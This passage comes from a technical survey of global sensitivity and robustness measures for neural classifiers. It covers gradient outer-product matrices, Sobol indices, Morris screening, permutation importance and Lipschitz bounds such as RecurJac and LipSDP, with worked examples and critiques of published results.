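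For a yes-or-no answer coded as 0 or 1, the derivative at "no" can be zero even when switching to "yes" changes the class. Horel and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that the score suits categorical features because a network treats them internally as continuous numbers.

### The gradient outer-product matrix

All of these measures treat features one at a time. Real disturbances often move several features together, as when a miscalibrated sensor raises all of its readings. The gradient outer-product matrix covers such combined changes. At each input, multiply every derivative by every other derivative and arrange the products in a square table, then average the tables over the inputs:

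M = average of g·gᵀ, where g is the gradient written as a column.

The entry in row i and column j is the average of (∂f/∂xi)·(∂f/∂xj). The diagonal therefore holds the mean squared derivatives from before. For f on the unit square, half of the inputs have gradient (2, 0) and contribute [[4, 0], [0, 0]], while the others have gradient (1, 1) and contribute [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. The average is

M = [[2.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]].

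For any direction v of length 1, vᵀMv is the mean squared derivative of f in that direction. If both features rise equally, v is (0.71, 0.71) and the value is 2. If x1 rises while x2 falls equally, the value is 1. The diagonal entries alone would give 1.5 in both cases, and the off-diagonal entry accounts for the difference. It is positive because the two derivatives have the same sign wherever neither is zero, so the effects of equal rises add together and those of opposite changes partly cancel.

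The eigenvectors of M are the directions in which f is most and least sensitive on average, and the eigenvalues are the mean squared derivatives along them. Here the eigenvalues are 2.62 and 0.38, and the first eigenvector is (0.97, 0.23), so the most sensitive direction is mostly x1. In an image classifier, the first eigenvector is a natural candidate for a universal perturbation, one fixed change that alters the decision on many inputs. The eigenvectors depend on the units of the inputs. If x1 is recorded in a unit ten times smaller, the first eigenvector becomes about (0.10, 0.99), which is almost entirely x2.

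Off-diagonal entries do not measure interaction between features, although they are easy to misread that way. *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability* (Duan and Ökten, 2023) adds half of the absolute off-diagonal entries in a feature's row to its mean squared derivative, and describes the added terms as second-order interactions. The function x1 + x2 has no interaction, yet its off-diagonal entry is 1. Conversely, the features of f interact on the square from −1 to 1, but the off-diagonal entry is 0 because the top triangle contributes +1 and the bottom one −1. Averaging outer products prevents cancellation only on the diagonal.

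Adding these terms still changes results. For f on the unit square, Duan and Ökten's formula gives 2.75 and 0.75, so the ratio between the features falls from 5 to 3.7. They also analysed a formula for how many new Ebola cases each case causes, using parameter ranges for Sierra Leone. One parameter had ranked below another on its activity score, a measure built from the eigenvectors of M, but the added terms made their scores nearly equal. The new score is sensible if the parameters may change together, but it isn't a better estimate of the effect of changing one alone.

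Activity scores also require choosing how many eigenvectors to include. For f, using both eigenvectors gives scores equal to the mean squared derivatives, 2.5 and 0.5. Using only the first lowers the score of x2 to 0.14.

The number of entries in the full matrix is the square of the number of features. This is manageable for a few thousand features, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 features, and its matrix would need about 90 gigabytes. The diagonal alone needs 600 kilobytes. Low-rank approximations, which keep only the leading eigenvectors, make the larger problem feasible without storing the full matrix.

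### Principal sensitivity analysis

Koyamada and colleagues called the use of these eigenvectors principal sensitivity analysis, after principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Principal sensitivity analysis applies the same calculation to gradients, without first subtracting their mean. The first eigenvector, drawn as an image, is the principal sensitivity map.

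The map keeps the relative signs of the pixels, which squaring removes. Its overall sign is arbitrary, so the analyst has to choose it. If the gradient is g at one input and −g at another, both contribute the same outer product, so they do not cancel as they would in a signed average.

For the main experiment, Koyamada and colleagues made artificial digits from ten fixed templates of 28 by 28 pixels. They flipped each pixel with probability 0.2 and added further noise. A network with one hidden layer of 500 units learned to classify the digits with an error of 0.36%. An ordinary sensitivity map for a digit showed which edges mattered. The principal map also distinguished edges that must be present from edges that must be absent, which made the unbroken shapes of 2, 4, 5 and 9 visible.

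The later eigenvectors were also informative. About ten of the 784 directions accounted for most of the network's sensitivity when distinguishing one digit from another. Koyamada and colleagues conclude that the classifier solves many pairwise problems with a small shared set of directions. This is plausible for digits that all come from ten templates but may not hold for more varied images.

The results were much less clear on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. People write digits in different positions and at different angles, so a given pixel can be part of a stroke in one image and background in another. The maps showed that the outer rim of the image doesn't matter, but little else in them was easy to interpret. Koyamada and colleagues recommend aligning the images first, as brain-imaging researchers do, but point out that digits of different classes have no common template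 to align to. Their evidence consists mainly of pictures and derivatives. They did not perturb images in the directions given by the maps to see whether the predicted class changed, so the experiments show what the network has learned more than how robust it is.

### Using the matrix to explain single predictions

Katakam (2026) uses M to improve explanations of individual predictions. A gradient at one input can be noisy, but an average over the training data shows which features the network uses consistently. Katakam multiplies the absolute gradient at each pixel of an image by that pixel's root-mean-square derivative, scaled so that the largest is 1. He also tests the diagonal of M alone, which produces the same heatmap for every image.

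Most of the tests use 8-by-8-pixel images in which a four-pixel shape determines the class. The score is the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the true shape. Katakam compares his methods with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. The last row of the table is for a larger network and rendered scenes of metal and rubber objects.

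| Task | Diagonal of M alone | Gradient weighted by M | Integrated Gradients | Random heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape adds brightness at a fixed place | 0.235 | 0.314 | 0.218 | 0.059 |
| Shape multiplies the background at a fixed place | 0.337 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| Shape moves and rotates | 0.080 | 0.233 | 0.540 | 0.061 |
| Rendered scenes | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.130 |

The averages help when the shape stays in one place. When it moves, the diagonal of M spreads over the whole image and does little better than chance. Koyamada and colleagues had the same problem with handwritten digits.

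On the rendered scenes, Katakam's weighted gradient scored slightly below a random heatmap, and the diagonal alone scored only slightly above one. The most strongly highlighted pixel of the diagonal map never fell on a relevant object in 500 images, whereas a random pixel did 16% of the time. Katakam concludes that his findings carry over to these scenes because both methods beat Integrated Gradients there, but given how poorly they compare with chance, the small test images are the only real support for the method.

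He reports that every method fails on a fourth small-image task, an XOR problem, and argues that this is because the gradients cancel on average. This explanation is also doubtful, because squared gradients can't cancel, and squared maps were the reproducible ones in the XOR experiment of Rasmussen and colleagues. The diagonal's top pixel was in fact inside the shape in half of the images, compared with 5% for a random heatmap. Several of the reported overlaps are negative, which is impossible, so the scoring of this task needs checking before anyone draws a conclusion from it.

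Katakam uses only the diagonal. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a method for tabular data, keeps the off-diagonal entries and multiplies the gradient by M after removing all but the leading eigenvectors. For f at (0.8, 0.2), the gradient is (2, 0), and multiplying it by the full M gives (5, 1). The feature x2 now receives some weight even though small changes to it have no effect at this input, so the explanation partly describes how the network behaves at other inputs.

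Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, multiply the input's deviation from the average state by the square root of M, without using the local gradient. Their networks forecast a sea-surface temperature index, which is regression rather than classification. The training data were 10,000 simulated years of Pacific climate, with 2,162 features at each time step. Computing M and its eigenvectors took 188 seconds, and each explanation took another 0.005 seconds.

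For one extreme El Niño event predicted ten months ahead, explanations from M agreed with those of similar inputs at 0.86 to 0.89, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.41 to 0.64 for plain gradients. Much of this advantage arises because M is the same for every input, so similar inputs usually get similar explanations however erratically the network behaves between them. Hui and colleagues provided better evidence with a physical test. When they changed the simulated climate in the direction the explanation gave for an extreme event, a strong event generally followed ten months later, and changing it in the opposite direction could prevent one. This showed that an average over many gradients had identified a change that mattered in the system itself, which few studies of image classifiers can check.

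### Rare steep regions

An average can hide a feature that has a very large effect on very few inputs. If the output has slope 100 in feature A on 0.1% of inputs and slope 0 elsewhere, while its slope in feature B is 1 everywhere, the average slope is 0.1 for A and 1 for B.

| Feature | Mean absolute | Root-mean-square | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 3.16 | 100 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean absolute derivative is ten times higher for B than for A, while the root-mean-square is about three times higher for A. Kucherenko and Iooss call the absolute and squared averages equivalent in practice because each limits the other. The mean absolute derivative can't exceed the root-mean-square, and the mean squared derivative can't exceed the mean absolute derivative times the maximum. With a maximum of 100, these limits are far too loose to preserve the ranking. The slopes of a saturated probability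 follow the same pattern as this example.

Pizarroso and colleagues group these averages into one family, the α-mean, which raises each absolute derivative to the power α, averages the results and takes the α-th root. The α-mean is the mean absolute derivative at α = 1 and the root-mean-square at α = 2, and it approaches the maximum as α grows. For feature A it is 0.1 at α = 1, 17.8 at α = 4 and 50 at α = 10, whereas for B it is always 1. The two curves cross at α = 1.5. A curve that keeps rising is a sign that the feature's effect is concentrated in a few inputs.

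They also prove a result that helps in choosing between the averages. It concerns an adversary who makes small changes to one feature across a whole dataset to get the largest total change in the output. If every input can move by the same small amount, the mean absolute derivative determines how large that total can be. If the limit applies to the sum of the squared changes, the root-mean-square derivative determines it. If the limit applies to the total amount of change, the maximum absolute derivative determines it, because the adversary does best by changing only the input with the largest one.

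The maximum in such a curve is the largest derivative among the sampled inputs. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of missing the steep region of feature A entirely, and every average for A is then 0. The bootstrap then gives an error bar of zero width, because it only reuses inputs already in the sample. A sample of about 3,000 inputs has a 95% chance of including at least one from the steep region, but calculating this requires knowing how large the region is. Small average gradients therefore do not prove robustness, and in practice plain gradients predict it poorly.

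## Measuring the effect of finite changes and output variance

An analyst can also measure sensitivity by changing a feature by a realistic amount and comparing the model's outputs before and after. This requires no access to the weights and works even when the model outputs only the predicted class. Finite changes can reveal a threshold that gradients miss. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that a function with a sharp transition far from the observed inputs has small derivatives at all of them, even if its predictions vary widely.

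### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide the variance of the output among the features, on the assumption that the features vary independently. Each feature i has two:

- The first-order index is the share of variance that the feature explains on its own: Var(E[f | xi]) / Var(f), where the expectation averages over all the other features.
- The total index also includes the feature's interactions: E[Var(f | all features except xi)] / Var(f). It is the average variance that remains when only xi still varies.

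For the small network f on the unit square, with evenly spread inputs, the output variance is 2/9. Averaging over x2 leaves the function x1 + (1 + x1²)/2, which has variance 17/90, so the first-order index of x1 is 0.85. Averaging over x1 leaves 1 + x2²/2, which has variance 1/45, so the index of x2 is 0.10. The remaining 0.05 is an interaction, because x2 affects the score only where it exceeds x1. Adding the interaction to each feature's index gives total indices of 0.90 for x1 and 0.15 for x2. These sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

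*An approximation theoretic perspective of the Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (2018) interprets the total index as an approximation error. The best approximation of f that ignores x2 has a mean squared error equal to 15% of the variance.

If the output is the decision, coded as 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" with a threshold of 1, the total indices of x1 and x2 become 0.89 and 0.36. The index of x2 more than doubles, and the interaction rises from 0.05 to 0.24, because x2 can change the class only when x1 is below 0.5.

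For most networks, the indices have to be estimated by sampling. The total index takes three steps:

1. Draw N random inputs and compute the output for each.
2. In each input, replace xi with a fresh random value, keep the other features and compute the output again.
3. Average the squared differences between the paired outputs, halve the result and divide it by the output variance.

For example, f is 1.6 at (0.8, 0.2). Replacing x1 with 0.3 lowers it to 0.6, a squared difference of 1, while replacing x2 with 0.9 raises it to 1.7, a squared difference of 0.01. The first-order index of xi is the covariance between the outputs of paired inputs that share only xi, divided by the output variance.

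Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) state in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* that estimating both indices for all d features takes N(d + 2) model evaluations. For a 784-pixel image and N = 1,000, that is 786,000. They develop a method that needs only N existing inputs and their outputs. It sorts the inputs into bins by the value of xi, computes the output variance in each bin, and averages these variances. The first-order index is one minus the ratio of this average to the total variance.

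The drawbacks of this saving are that total indices need far more samples and small indices are easily lost in noise. Portone and colleagues tested a function with 1,000 inputs whose first-order indices add up to 0.35. The positive estimates added up to 4.37 with 1,000 samples, although the true sum can never exceed 1, and to 0.36 with 100,000 samples. Portone and colleagues therefore discard small estimates. They set the cut-off using the negative estimates, which can only be noise. Their CIFAR-10 experiment had 174,128 inputs, but these were the network's weights, so the experiment does not show which pixels matter.

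### A bound from the mean squared derivative

Gradients can give an upper limit on the total index. If the features vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, Sobol and Kucherenko's inequality states that

total index of xi ≤ (mean squared derivative with respect to xi) / (π² · Var(f)).

For f, the mean squared derivatives of 2.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2 give upper bounds of 1.14 and 0.23 on the total indices, whose true values are 0.90 and 0.15. The bound for x1 is uninformative because no total index can exceed 1. The bound for x2 is useful because it proves that x2 accounts for less than a quarter of the variance. The inequality can therefore show that a feature contributes little to the variance, but it can't establish that a feature matters.

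The constant depends on the distribution and is easy to get wrong. Duan and Ökten give a general constant for other distributions, but for uniformly distributed features it equals 1 instead of 1/π², which would loosen the bound for x2 from 0.23 to 2.25. For features between −1 and 1, they print 1/(4π²) in a related bound for activity scores, but the correct constant is 4/π². The printed constant would give a bound of 0.08 for a model that outputs x1, whose total index is 1.

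A ranking by derivatives can also differ from a ranking by variance. *Global Activity Scores* (Yue and Ökten, 2025) revisits a function that Sobol and Kucherenko designed to show this. The function is the sum of four centred features plus 50·(x1 − ½)(x2 − ½)⁵. The total index is 0.289 for both x1 and x2, but their mean squared derivatives are 1.2 and 3.3. The fifth power is nearly flat in the middle of x2's range and steep at the ends, and squaring the derivative gives those ends a large weight.

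### Morris screening and global activity scores

Morris screening is a less compute-intensive way to find the features that have little effect. It divides each feature's range into a few levels, starts at a random grid point and moves one feature at a time by a fixed step Δ. The change in output divided by Δ is an elementary effect. A path of d + 1 evaluations gives one elementary effect for each of the d features, and the analyst repeats this for r random paths. The average absolute effect, μ*, measures how strongly a feature affects the output. A large standard deviation σ of the signed effects indicates non-linearity or interaction with other features.

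With four levels (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1) and a step of 2/3, f has eight possible elementary effects for each feature. They average 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, the same as the mean absolute derivatives in this example. Their standard deviation is 0.43 for both features, so neither feature has a constant effect.

Yue and Ökten introduce global activity scores, a finite-change version of the activity scores from the gradient outer-product matrix. The method replaces each derivative with the slope between the feature's current value and a second random value, averages the outer products of these slopes, and computes the scores from the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. With all the eigenvectors included, a feature's score is its mean squared slope. For f, the scores are 2.44 for x1 and 0.44 for x2.

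| Measure | x1 | x2 | Evaluations for d features | For 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol index | 0.90 | 0.15 | N(d + 1) | 785,000 (N = 1,000) |
| Morris μ* | 1.5 | 0.5 | r(d + 1) | 39,250 (r = 50) |
| Global activity score | 2.44 | 0.44 | N(10d + 1) | 7.8 million (N = 1,000) |

Yue and Ökten recommend their global activity scores for noisy models. Their main test has ten features with average slopes from 1 to 10, and they estimated derivatives by moving each feature by 0.001. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each output then causes an error of about 14 in a slope estimate, which is larger than any of the average slopes. At ten times this noise, the mean squared derivative no longer identified the important features, while the global activity scores (with all eigenvectors) still matched the Sobol ranking for all but two of them. At a hundred times this noise, the global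 activity scores deteriorated too.

The advantage is smaller than it looks. Yue and Ökten remark that the much simpler Morris μ* was at least as robust in the same test. Backpropagation also computes derivatives without taking a step, so noise is rarely a problem for a trained network in evaluation mode. It matters more for a classifier behind an interface that rounds its probabilities, where tiny steps produce either no change or a sudden jump.

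### Sensitivity and importance

Permutation importance is the most common measure that requires no access to a model's internals, only its outputs and the correct answers. Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the inputs, which breaks the feature's connection with the correct answers, and records how much the model's error increases.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, prove that permutation importance is twice the total Sobol index before division by the variance if the model predicts perfectly, the loss is squared error and the features are independent. For f, this gives 0.40 for x1 and 0.067 for x2.

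For a classifier judged on accuracy, the two can be very different. Suppose a two-class model has the score 0.1·a + b and predicts "positive" if the score is above 0. The true class is "positive" when a = 1 and "negative" when a = −1, and the two classes are equally common. The feature b is independent of a and equals 0 for 99% of inputs and 100 for the rest. The model is right 99.5% of the time.

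- Feature b explains more than 99.9% of the variance of the score. Shuffling it changes which inputs get the value 100 but leaves the accuracy at 99.5%, so its importance is zero.
- Feature a explains about 0.01% of the variance. Shuffling it reduces the accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing.

Sensitivity and permutation importance can still differ when the output is the decision. If a classifier bases every decision on a feature unrelated to the true class, it is right half the time. Shuffling the feature changes half of the decisions but leaves the accuracy at 50%. Permutation importance is then zero, although anyone who controls the feature controls every decision. Sensitivity, rather than importance, is therefore the relevant measure for robustness.

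### Correlated features

Independent sampling and permutation both create combinations of feature values that never occur in the data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes gender and pregnancy, for which permutation produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contains no such inputs, so the model's outputs for them depend on how it extrapolates.

In the earlier example of wages and total income, suppose the applicants are evenly spread over the half of the square where wages (x2) are below total income (x1), so f = 2·x1 for all of them. Shuffling x2 leaves one applicant in six with wages above their total income. These impossible applicants raise the estimated total index of x2 from 0 to 0.025. The error is small here because f continues smoothly across the diagonal, but a trained network's output may vary much more erratically outside its data.

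Hooker and Mentch tested this with ten features and a known linear formula. Features x1 to x5 all had the same coefficient, and the correlation parameter between x1 and x2 was 0.9. For random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 examples, x1 and x2 ranked above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9, which had a larger coefficient. For linear models, all the features ranked correctly. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the test with different software, permutation inflated the importance of x1 and x2 for the random forest, but the values for the neural network were close to those for independent features. Correlation can therefore cause these errors, but whether a particular network makes them depends on how it extrapolates.

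The usual solution is to draw each replacement value from the feature's distribution given all the other features, so that the changed input remains realistic. To do this, Borgonovo and colleagues convert every feature to a normal scale, predict it from the others, shuffle the prediction errors and convert the results back. They prove that this preserves the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the features, meaning that the features are jointly normal on the converted scale.

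They applied the method to the Boston housing data, which has 506 entries and 13 features. This is a regression problem, but extrapolation affects classifiers in the same way. In a linear model with interactions, ordinary permutation gave the zoning feature ZN an importance of about 220, although the variance of the house values is only 84. Conditional shuffling reduced this to 0.72, while their other conditional method, which uses artificial copies of the features called knockoffs, gave 54. The two conditional methods disagree by a factor of 75, so the choice of conditional model can matter as much as the decision to use one.

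Conditional sampling also needs an extra model for every feature. This is easy for a table with eight columns, but for a photograph it means predicting each pixel from all the others. Dropping a feature and retraining avoids the conditional model, and Hooker and Mentch found that it gave similar rankings. However, retraining shows how much information the other features contain, not how sensitive the original network is.

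Conditional sampling also changes what the total index means. According to *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026), two perfectly correlated features can both have a total index of 0. For example, if a model adds two identical sensor readings, neither can vary while the other stays fixed, so conditional sampling gives both an index of 0. Yet a fault in one sensor would change the output. To assess robustness to such faults, the analyst has to break the correlation by changing one reading while holding the other fixed, using changes as large as a fault could cause. Conditional sampling is appropriate for measuring how the output varies across normal inputs.

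When features are correlated, a feature's first-order index can also exceed its total index, which can't happen when features are independent. For the applicants whose wages are below their income, the first-order indices of income (x1) and wages (x2) are 1 and 0.25, and the total indices are 0.75 and 0. Wages explain a quarter of the variance because they help to predict income, even though the network doesn't respond to them. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) therefore uses four indices per feature, to separate a feature's own influence from its influence through correlated features. Shapley effects, which are also commonly used for correlated features, combine the two into a single share. With two features, each share is the average of the first-order and total index, so wages would get 12.5% of the variance even though they don't affect any applicant's score.

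### Results on neural classifiers

*Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (Miao and Matveev, 2025) computes Sobol indices for a network that predicts diabetes from eight features in the Pima dataset. The network had one hidden layer of ten units, was trained on 500 examples and reached 82.5% accuracy on 200 test examples. Miao and Matveev increased the sample size from 128 to 65,536 points before judging that the indices had converged. Glucose, body mass index and age had the largest first-order indices.

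To check the ranking, Miao and Matveev retrained the network on the four most influential features, which were these three and insulin. The accuracy was about 80%, compared with about 69% for the other four features. The difference between 80% and 82.5% is within the error expected from 200 examples. The 69% is close to the 65% that a classifier would get on the full dataset by always predicting "no diabetes". The features ranked highest are clearly more informative, but retraining only tests how important the features are. They did not test whether errors in glucose change more diagnoses than errors in blood pressure.

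Correlated inputs are a concern here too, because independent sampling can pair an age of 21 with a dozen pregnancies. The records that Miao and Matveev print also include insulin and skin-thickness values of 0, which presumably stand for missing measurements. Some of the network's response to insulin may therefore reflect whether the patient had the test.

Miao and Matveev consider the method practically impossible for large image networks. Using 65,536 samples for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values would take about 200 million evaluations.

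In *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024) used much smaller samples for a network that classifies MNIST digits with 99% accuracy. They took 50 samples for the Morris method, 300 for Sobol and 1,000 for the mean squared derivative. They ranked the 784 pixels by several measures and tested how accurately subsets of the pixels identify the digits.

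All the methods gave similar results for the top 684 pixels, which is unsurprising because keeping 684 removes only 100 pixels from images with mostly blank borders. With the top 84 pixels, Morris gave the highest accuracy, although no method reached 80%. Overall, Morris and the total Sobol index performed best, while the mean squared derivative was inconsistent. Sadeghi and Matwin also describe the total index from FAST, a Fourier-based method for estimating Sobol indices, as inconsistent, but later list FAST among the methods with the best pixel maps. This comparison supports Morris as a first choice for finding informative pixels with little computation. It provides little evidence about robustness, because Sadeghi and Matwin removed pixels instead of perturbing them.

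For image classifiers, treating a change to the whole image as one feature reduces the number of features. Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, varied the brightness, rotation and tilt of a weld photograph, which gave them three features instead of 50,176 pixels. They ran a classifier on 1,000 altered versions of the photograph and fitted a polynomial to the log-odds of its predicted probabilities. The terms of the polynomial are orthogonal, so each contributes a separate part of the variance. Terms that contain only tilt give its first-order index, and terms that contain tilt and brightness give their interaction.

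Their second experiment used a BMW classifier that checks the emblems on cars. They photographed an emblem at 100 combinations of brightness and rotation. Adding up the interactions they report gives the total indices:

| Feature | Weld: first-order | Weld: total | Emblem: first-order | Emblem: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Rotation | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
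| Tilt | 0.37 | 0.69 | not varied | not varied |

Tilt has the largest influence on the weld classifier. Bahr and colleagues write that brightness and rotation each have an influence of 0.03 on it, but in their table 0.03 is the interaction between the two. For the emblem classifier, the interaction between brightness and rotation is 0.40, which is larger than the effect of either alone, so testing them one at a time would miss much of their combined effect.

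The emblem indices are rough because the polynomial's relative error was 0.23, compared with 0.057 for the weld. They also depend on the chosen ranges. Bahr and colleagues rotated the emblem by up to 180 degrees in either direction, and a narrower range would probably reduce the share for rotation. The weld indices describe the classifier's response to variations of a single photograph, and Bahr and colleagues leave open whether they hold for other photographs. A model-level measure would require repeating the analysis on many photographs and averaging the variances.

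## Bounding the largest effect of each feature

A sample of inputs, however large, can miss a small region where the network is steep. But the network's weights limit how steep it can be anywhere, so an analyst with access to them can compute a worst-case bound that holds at every input in the domain.

The partial Lipschitz constant of feature i is the smallest number L_i such that changing the feature by e, with the other features fixed, changes the score by at most L_i·e everywhere in the domain. On a box, it equals the largest absolute value of the derivative ∂f/∂xi. The small network f has gradient (2, 0) or (1, 1) on the unit square, so its constants are exactly 2 for x1 and 1 for x2. Larger networks have too many linear pieces to list, so most methods compute an upper bound on each constant instead.

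### Products of weights

The simplest bound covers the whole input at once. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies an activation such as ReLU, whose slope never exceeds 1, so it can stretch a change by at most the spectral norm (the largest singular value) of its weight matrix. The whole network can stretch a change by at most the product of these norms. Both weight matrices of f have spectral norm √2, so the bound is 2, which is exact here. If we measure changes in the max norm instead, the corresponding matrix norms are both 2 and the bound is 4, twice the true value.

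This bound takes very little computation, but it can be very loose for deep networks because it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) describes SeqLip, a refinement that measures how well neighbouring layers align. If their directions were random and independent, the bound would overstate the Lipschitz constant by a factor of at least π wherever two wide layers meet, or almost 100 for a network with five layers. The factor of π is only a rough guide, because the layers of a real network are not independent, as Luo points out, and because it requires each layer's largest singular value to be far above its second largest.

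Multiplying the absolute values of the weights gives a separate bound for each feature. With one hidden layer, the bound for feature i is the sum, over the hidden units, of the absolute weight from the feature to the unit times the absolute weight from the unit to the output. A deeper network requires one matrix multiplication per layer. The only assumption is that the slope of the activation stays between −1 and 1.

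For f, each feature reaches the output through two hidden units, and each route contributes 1, so the absolute-weight bound is 2 for both x1 and x2. The true values are 2 and 1, so the bound is valid but doesn't show that x1 has the larger effect. The bound can also rank features in the wrong order. If the network had a third feature that added 1.5·x3 to the score, the bounds would be 2 for x2 and 1.5 for x3, although x3 has the larger effect.

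An upper bound is therefore not enough to rank features. To prove that one feature has a larger worst-case effect than another, the analyst needs a lower bound for the first that exceeds the upper bound for the second. A feature's derivative at any real input is a lower bound on its worst-case effect. The derivative with respect to x1 is 2 at (0.8, 0.2), so a proof that the derivative with respect to x2 never exceeds 1 would show that x1 has the larger worst-case effect.

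### Intervals for the derivatives

The absolute-weight bound is loose for x2 because it adds the magnitudes of contributions with opposite signs. The derivative of f with respect to x2 is s1 − s2, where s1 and s2 are the slopes of the two hidden units. Each slope lies between 0 and 1, so the derivative lies between −1 and 1. The derivative with respect to x1 is s1 + s2, which can reach 2. Keeping the signs therefore gives the exact constants.

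With one hidden layer, keeping the signs of the weights can at most halve the bound. If the positive products of weights add up to P and the negative ones to −N, the absolute-weight bound is P + N, while the bound that keeps the signs is the larger of P and N. Further improvement requires knowing which hidden units are active on the domain.

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, compute such bounds for deeper networks. The name refers to the Jacobian, the matrix that holds the derivative of every output with respect to every feature. Their algorithm has three steps:

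1. Bound the input to each hidden unit over the whole region.
2. Convert each of these ranges into a range of slopes. A ReLU unit has slope 1 if its input is never negative and slope 0 if its input is never positive. Otherwise, its slope can be anything from 0 to 1.
3. Work backwards from the output, and bound the derivative with respect to each hidden unit and finally each feature.

On the unit square, the input to the first hidden unit of f ranges from 0 to 2, so the unit's slope is 1. The input to the second ranges from −1 to 1, so that unit's slope is uncertain. The derivative of f therefore lies between 1 and 2 for x1 and between 0 and 1 for x2. These intervals give the exact constants. Since neither contains negative values, raising either feature never lowers the score.

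In a deep network, ordinary interval arithmetic quickly becomes loose because it uses the worst case separately at every layer, even when those worst cases cannot occur together. RecurJac avoids some of this looseness. If the sign of the derivative with respect to a hidden unit is already established, it determines which end of the unit's slope range is the worst case. RecurJac fixes the slope there, merges the weight matrices on either side, and repeats the calculation on a network one layer shallower.

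For a network with L layers, this takes at most L times the computation of Fast-Lip, an earlier method without the recursion. Zhang and colleagues report constants up to two orders of magnitude smaller than those of the best non-recursive method. They also state that Fast-Lip gives useful robustness guarantees only for networks with fewer than four layers.

The printed formula for Fast-Lip from Luo takes the larger of the two ends of the interval, but it should take the larger of their absolute values. For −f, the derivative with respect to x2 lies between −1 and 0, so the printed formula would give x2 a bound of 0 instead of 1.

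A smaller domain can give a much better bound. If x1 is at least 0.5 and x2 is at most 0.5, both hidden units of f are always active, and the interval for x2 shrinks to exactly 0. On a larger domain, more units have uncertain slopes. Dividing the domain into smaller boxes helps, but halving every feature's range produces 2^d boxes for d features, which is far too many for an image.

The algorithm also assumes that the activation function never decreases as its input increases. This is true of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, but GELU, which is common in transformers (the architecture behind most language models), decreases slightly over part of its input range.

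### Semidefinite programming

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, treat the problem as a semidefinite program. This is a type of convex optimisation in which a matrix must have no positive eigenvalues (or no negative ones), and standard solvers can find its global optimum. Their method, LipSDP, compares two inputs. Suppose that the input to a ReLU unit changes by u between them and its output changes by v. The slope is never below 0 or above 1, so v lies between 0 and u, and

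v·(u − v) ≥ 0.

LipSDP replaces every activation with this inequality and searches for the smallest Lipschitz constant that follows from all the inequalities together. For x2 in the small network, the proof is short enough to write out. If x2 changes by d, the inputs to the two hidden units change by d and −d. Their outputs change by v1 and v2, so the score changes by v1 + v2. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

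(v1 + v2)² = d² − (d − v1 + v2)² − 2·[v1·(d − v1) + v2·(−d − v2)].

The expression in square brackets is the sum of the two inequalities, so it cannot be negative. The squared change in the score is therefore at most d², which proves a bound of 1 for x2. The solver must find the multipliers that make such a proof work, which here are 2 for both units. The same method gives a bound of 2 for x1, so LipSDP also recovers the exact constants.

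The method has three variants, which trade accuracy for speed:

- LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer.
- LipSDP-Neuron uses one multiplier per hidden unit.
- LipSDP-Network adds a constraint for every pair of hidden units, so the number of multipliers grows with the square of the number of units.

For a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 units, LipSDP-Neuron took 735 seconds and LipSDP-Layer took 473. Fazlyab and colleagues also used LipSDP-Neuron on a network with 500 layers and 50,000 hidden units, which took about 12 minutes. They split this network into blocks of five layers and multiplied the blocks' bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of multiplying layer norms.

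LipSDP-Network assumes that, for any two units, the difference between their output changes lies between 0 and the difference between their input changes. Pauli and colleagues later showed with a counterexample that this is false. Suppose one ReLU unit's input rises from 0 to 1 while another's rises from −2 to 0. The first unit's input rises by 1 less than the second's, but its output rises by 1 more. LipSDP-Network can therefore return an invalid bound. The other two variants do not make this assumption.

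The evidence for LipSDP's accuracy is also incomplete. On MNIST digit classifiers with five hidden layers, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and another method, CPLip. Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that the true constants are very close to what they call the naive lower bound, which is the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, without the activations. But this number can exceed the true constant. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) outputs x, so its constant is 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2.

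LipSDP can't return less than the product, because a slope of 1 at every unit always satisfies its inequalities. The experiment therefore shows that LipSDP came close to the smallest value it could return, but not how close that was to the true value. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), LipSDP returns 2 because its inequalities allow both units to be active at once, which never happens.

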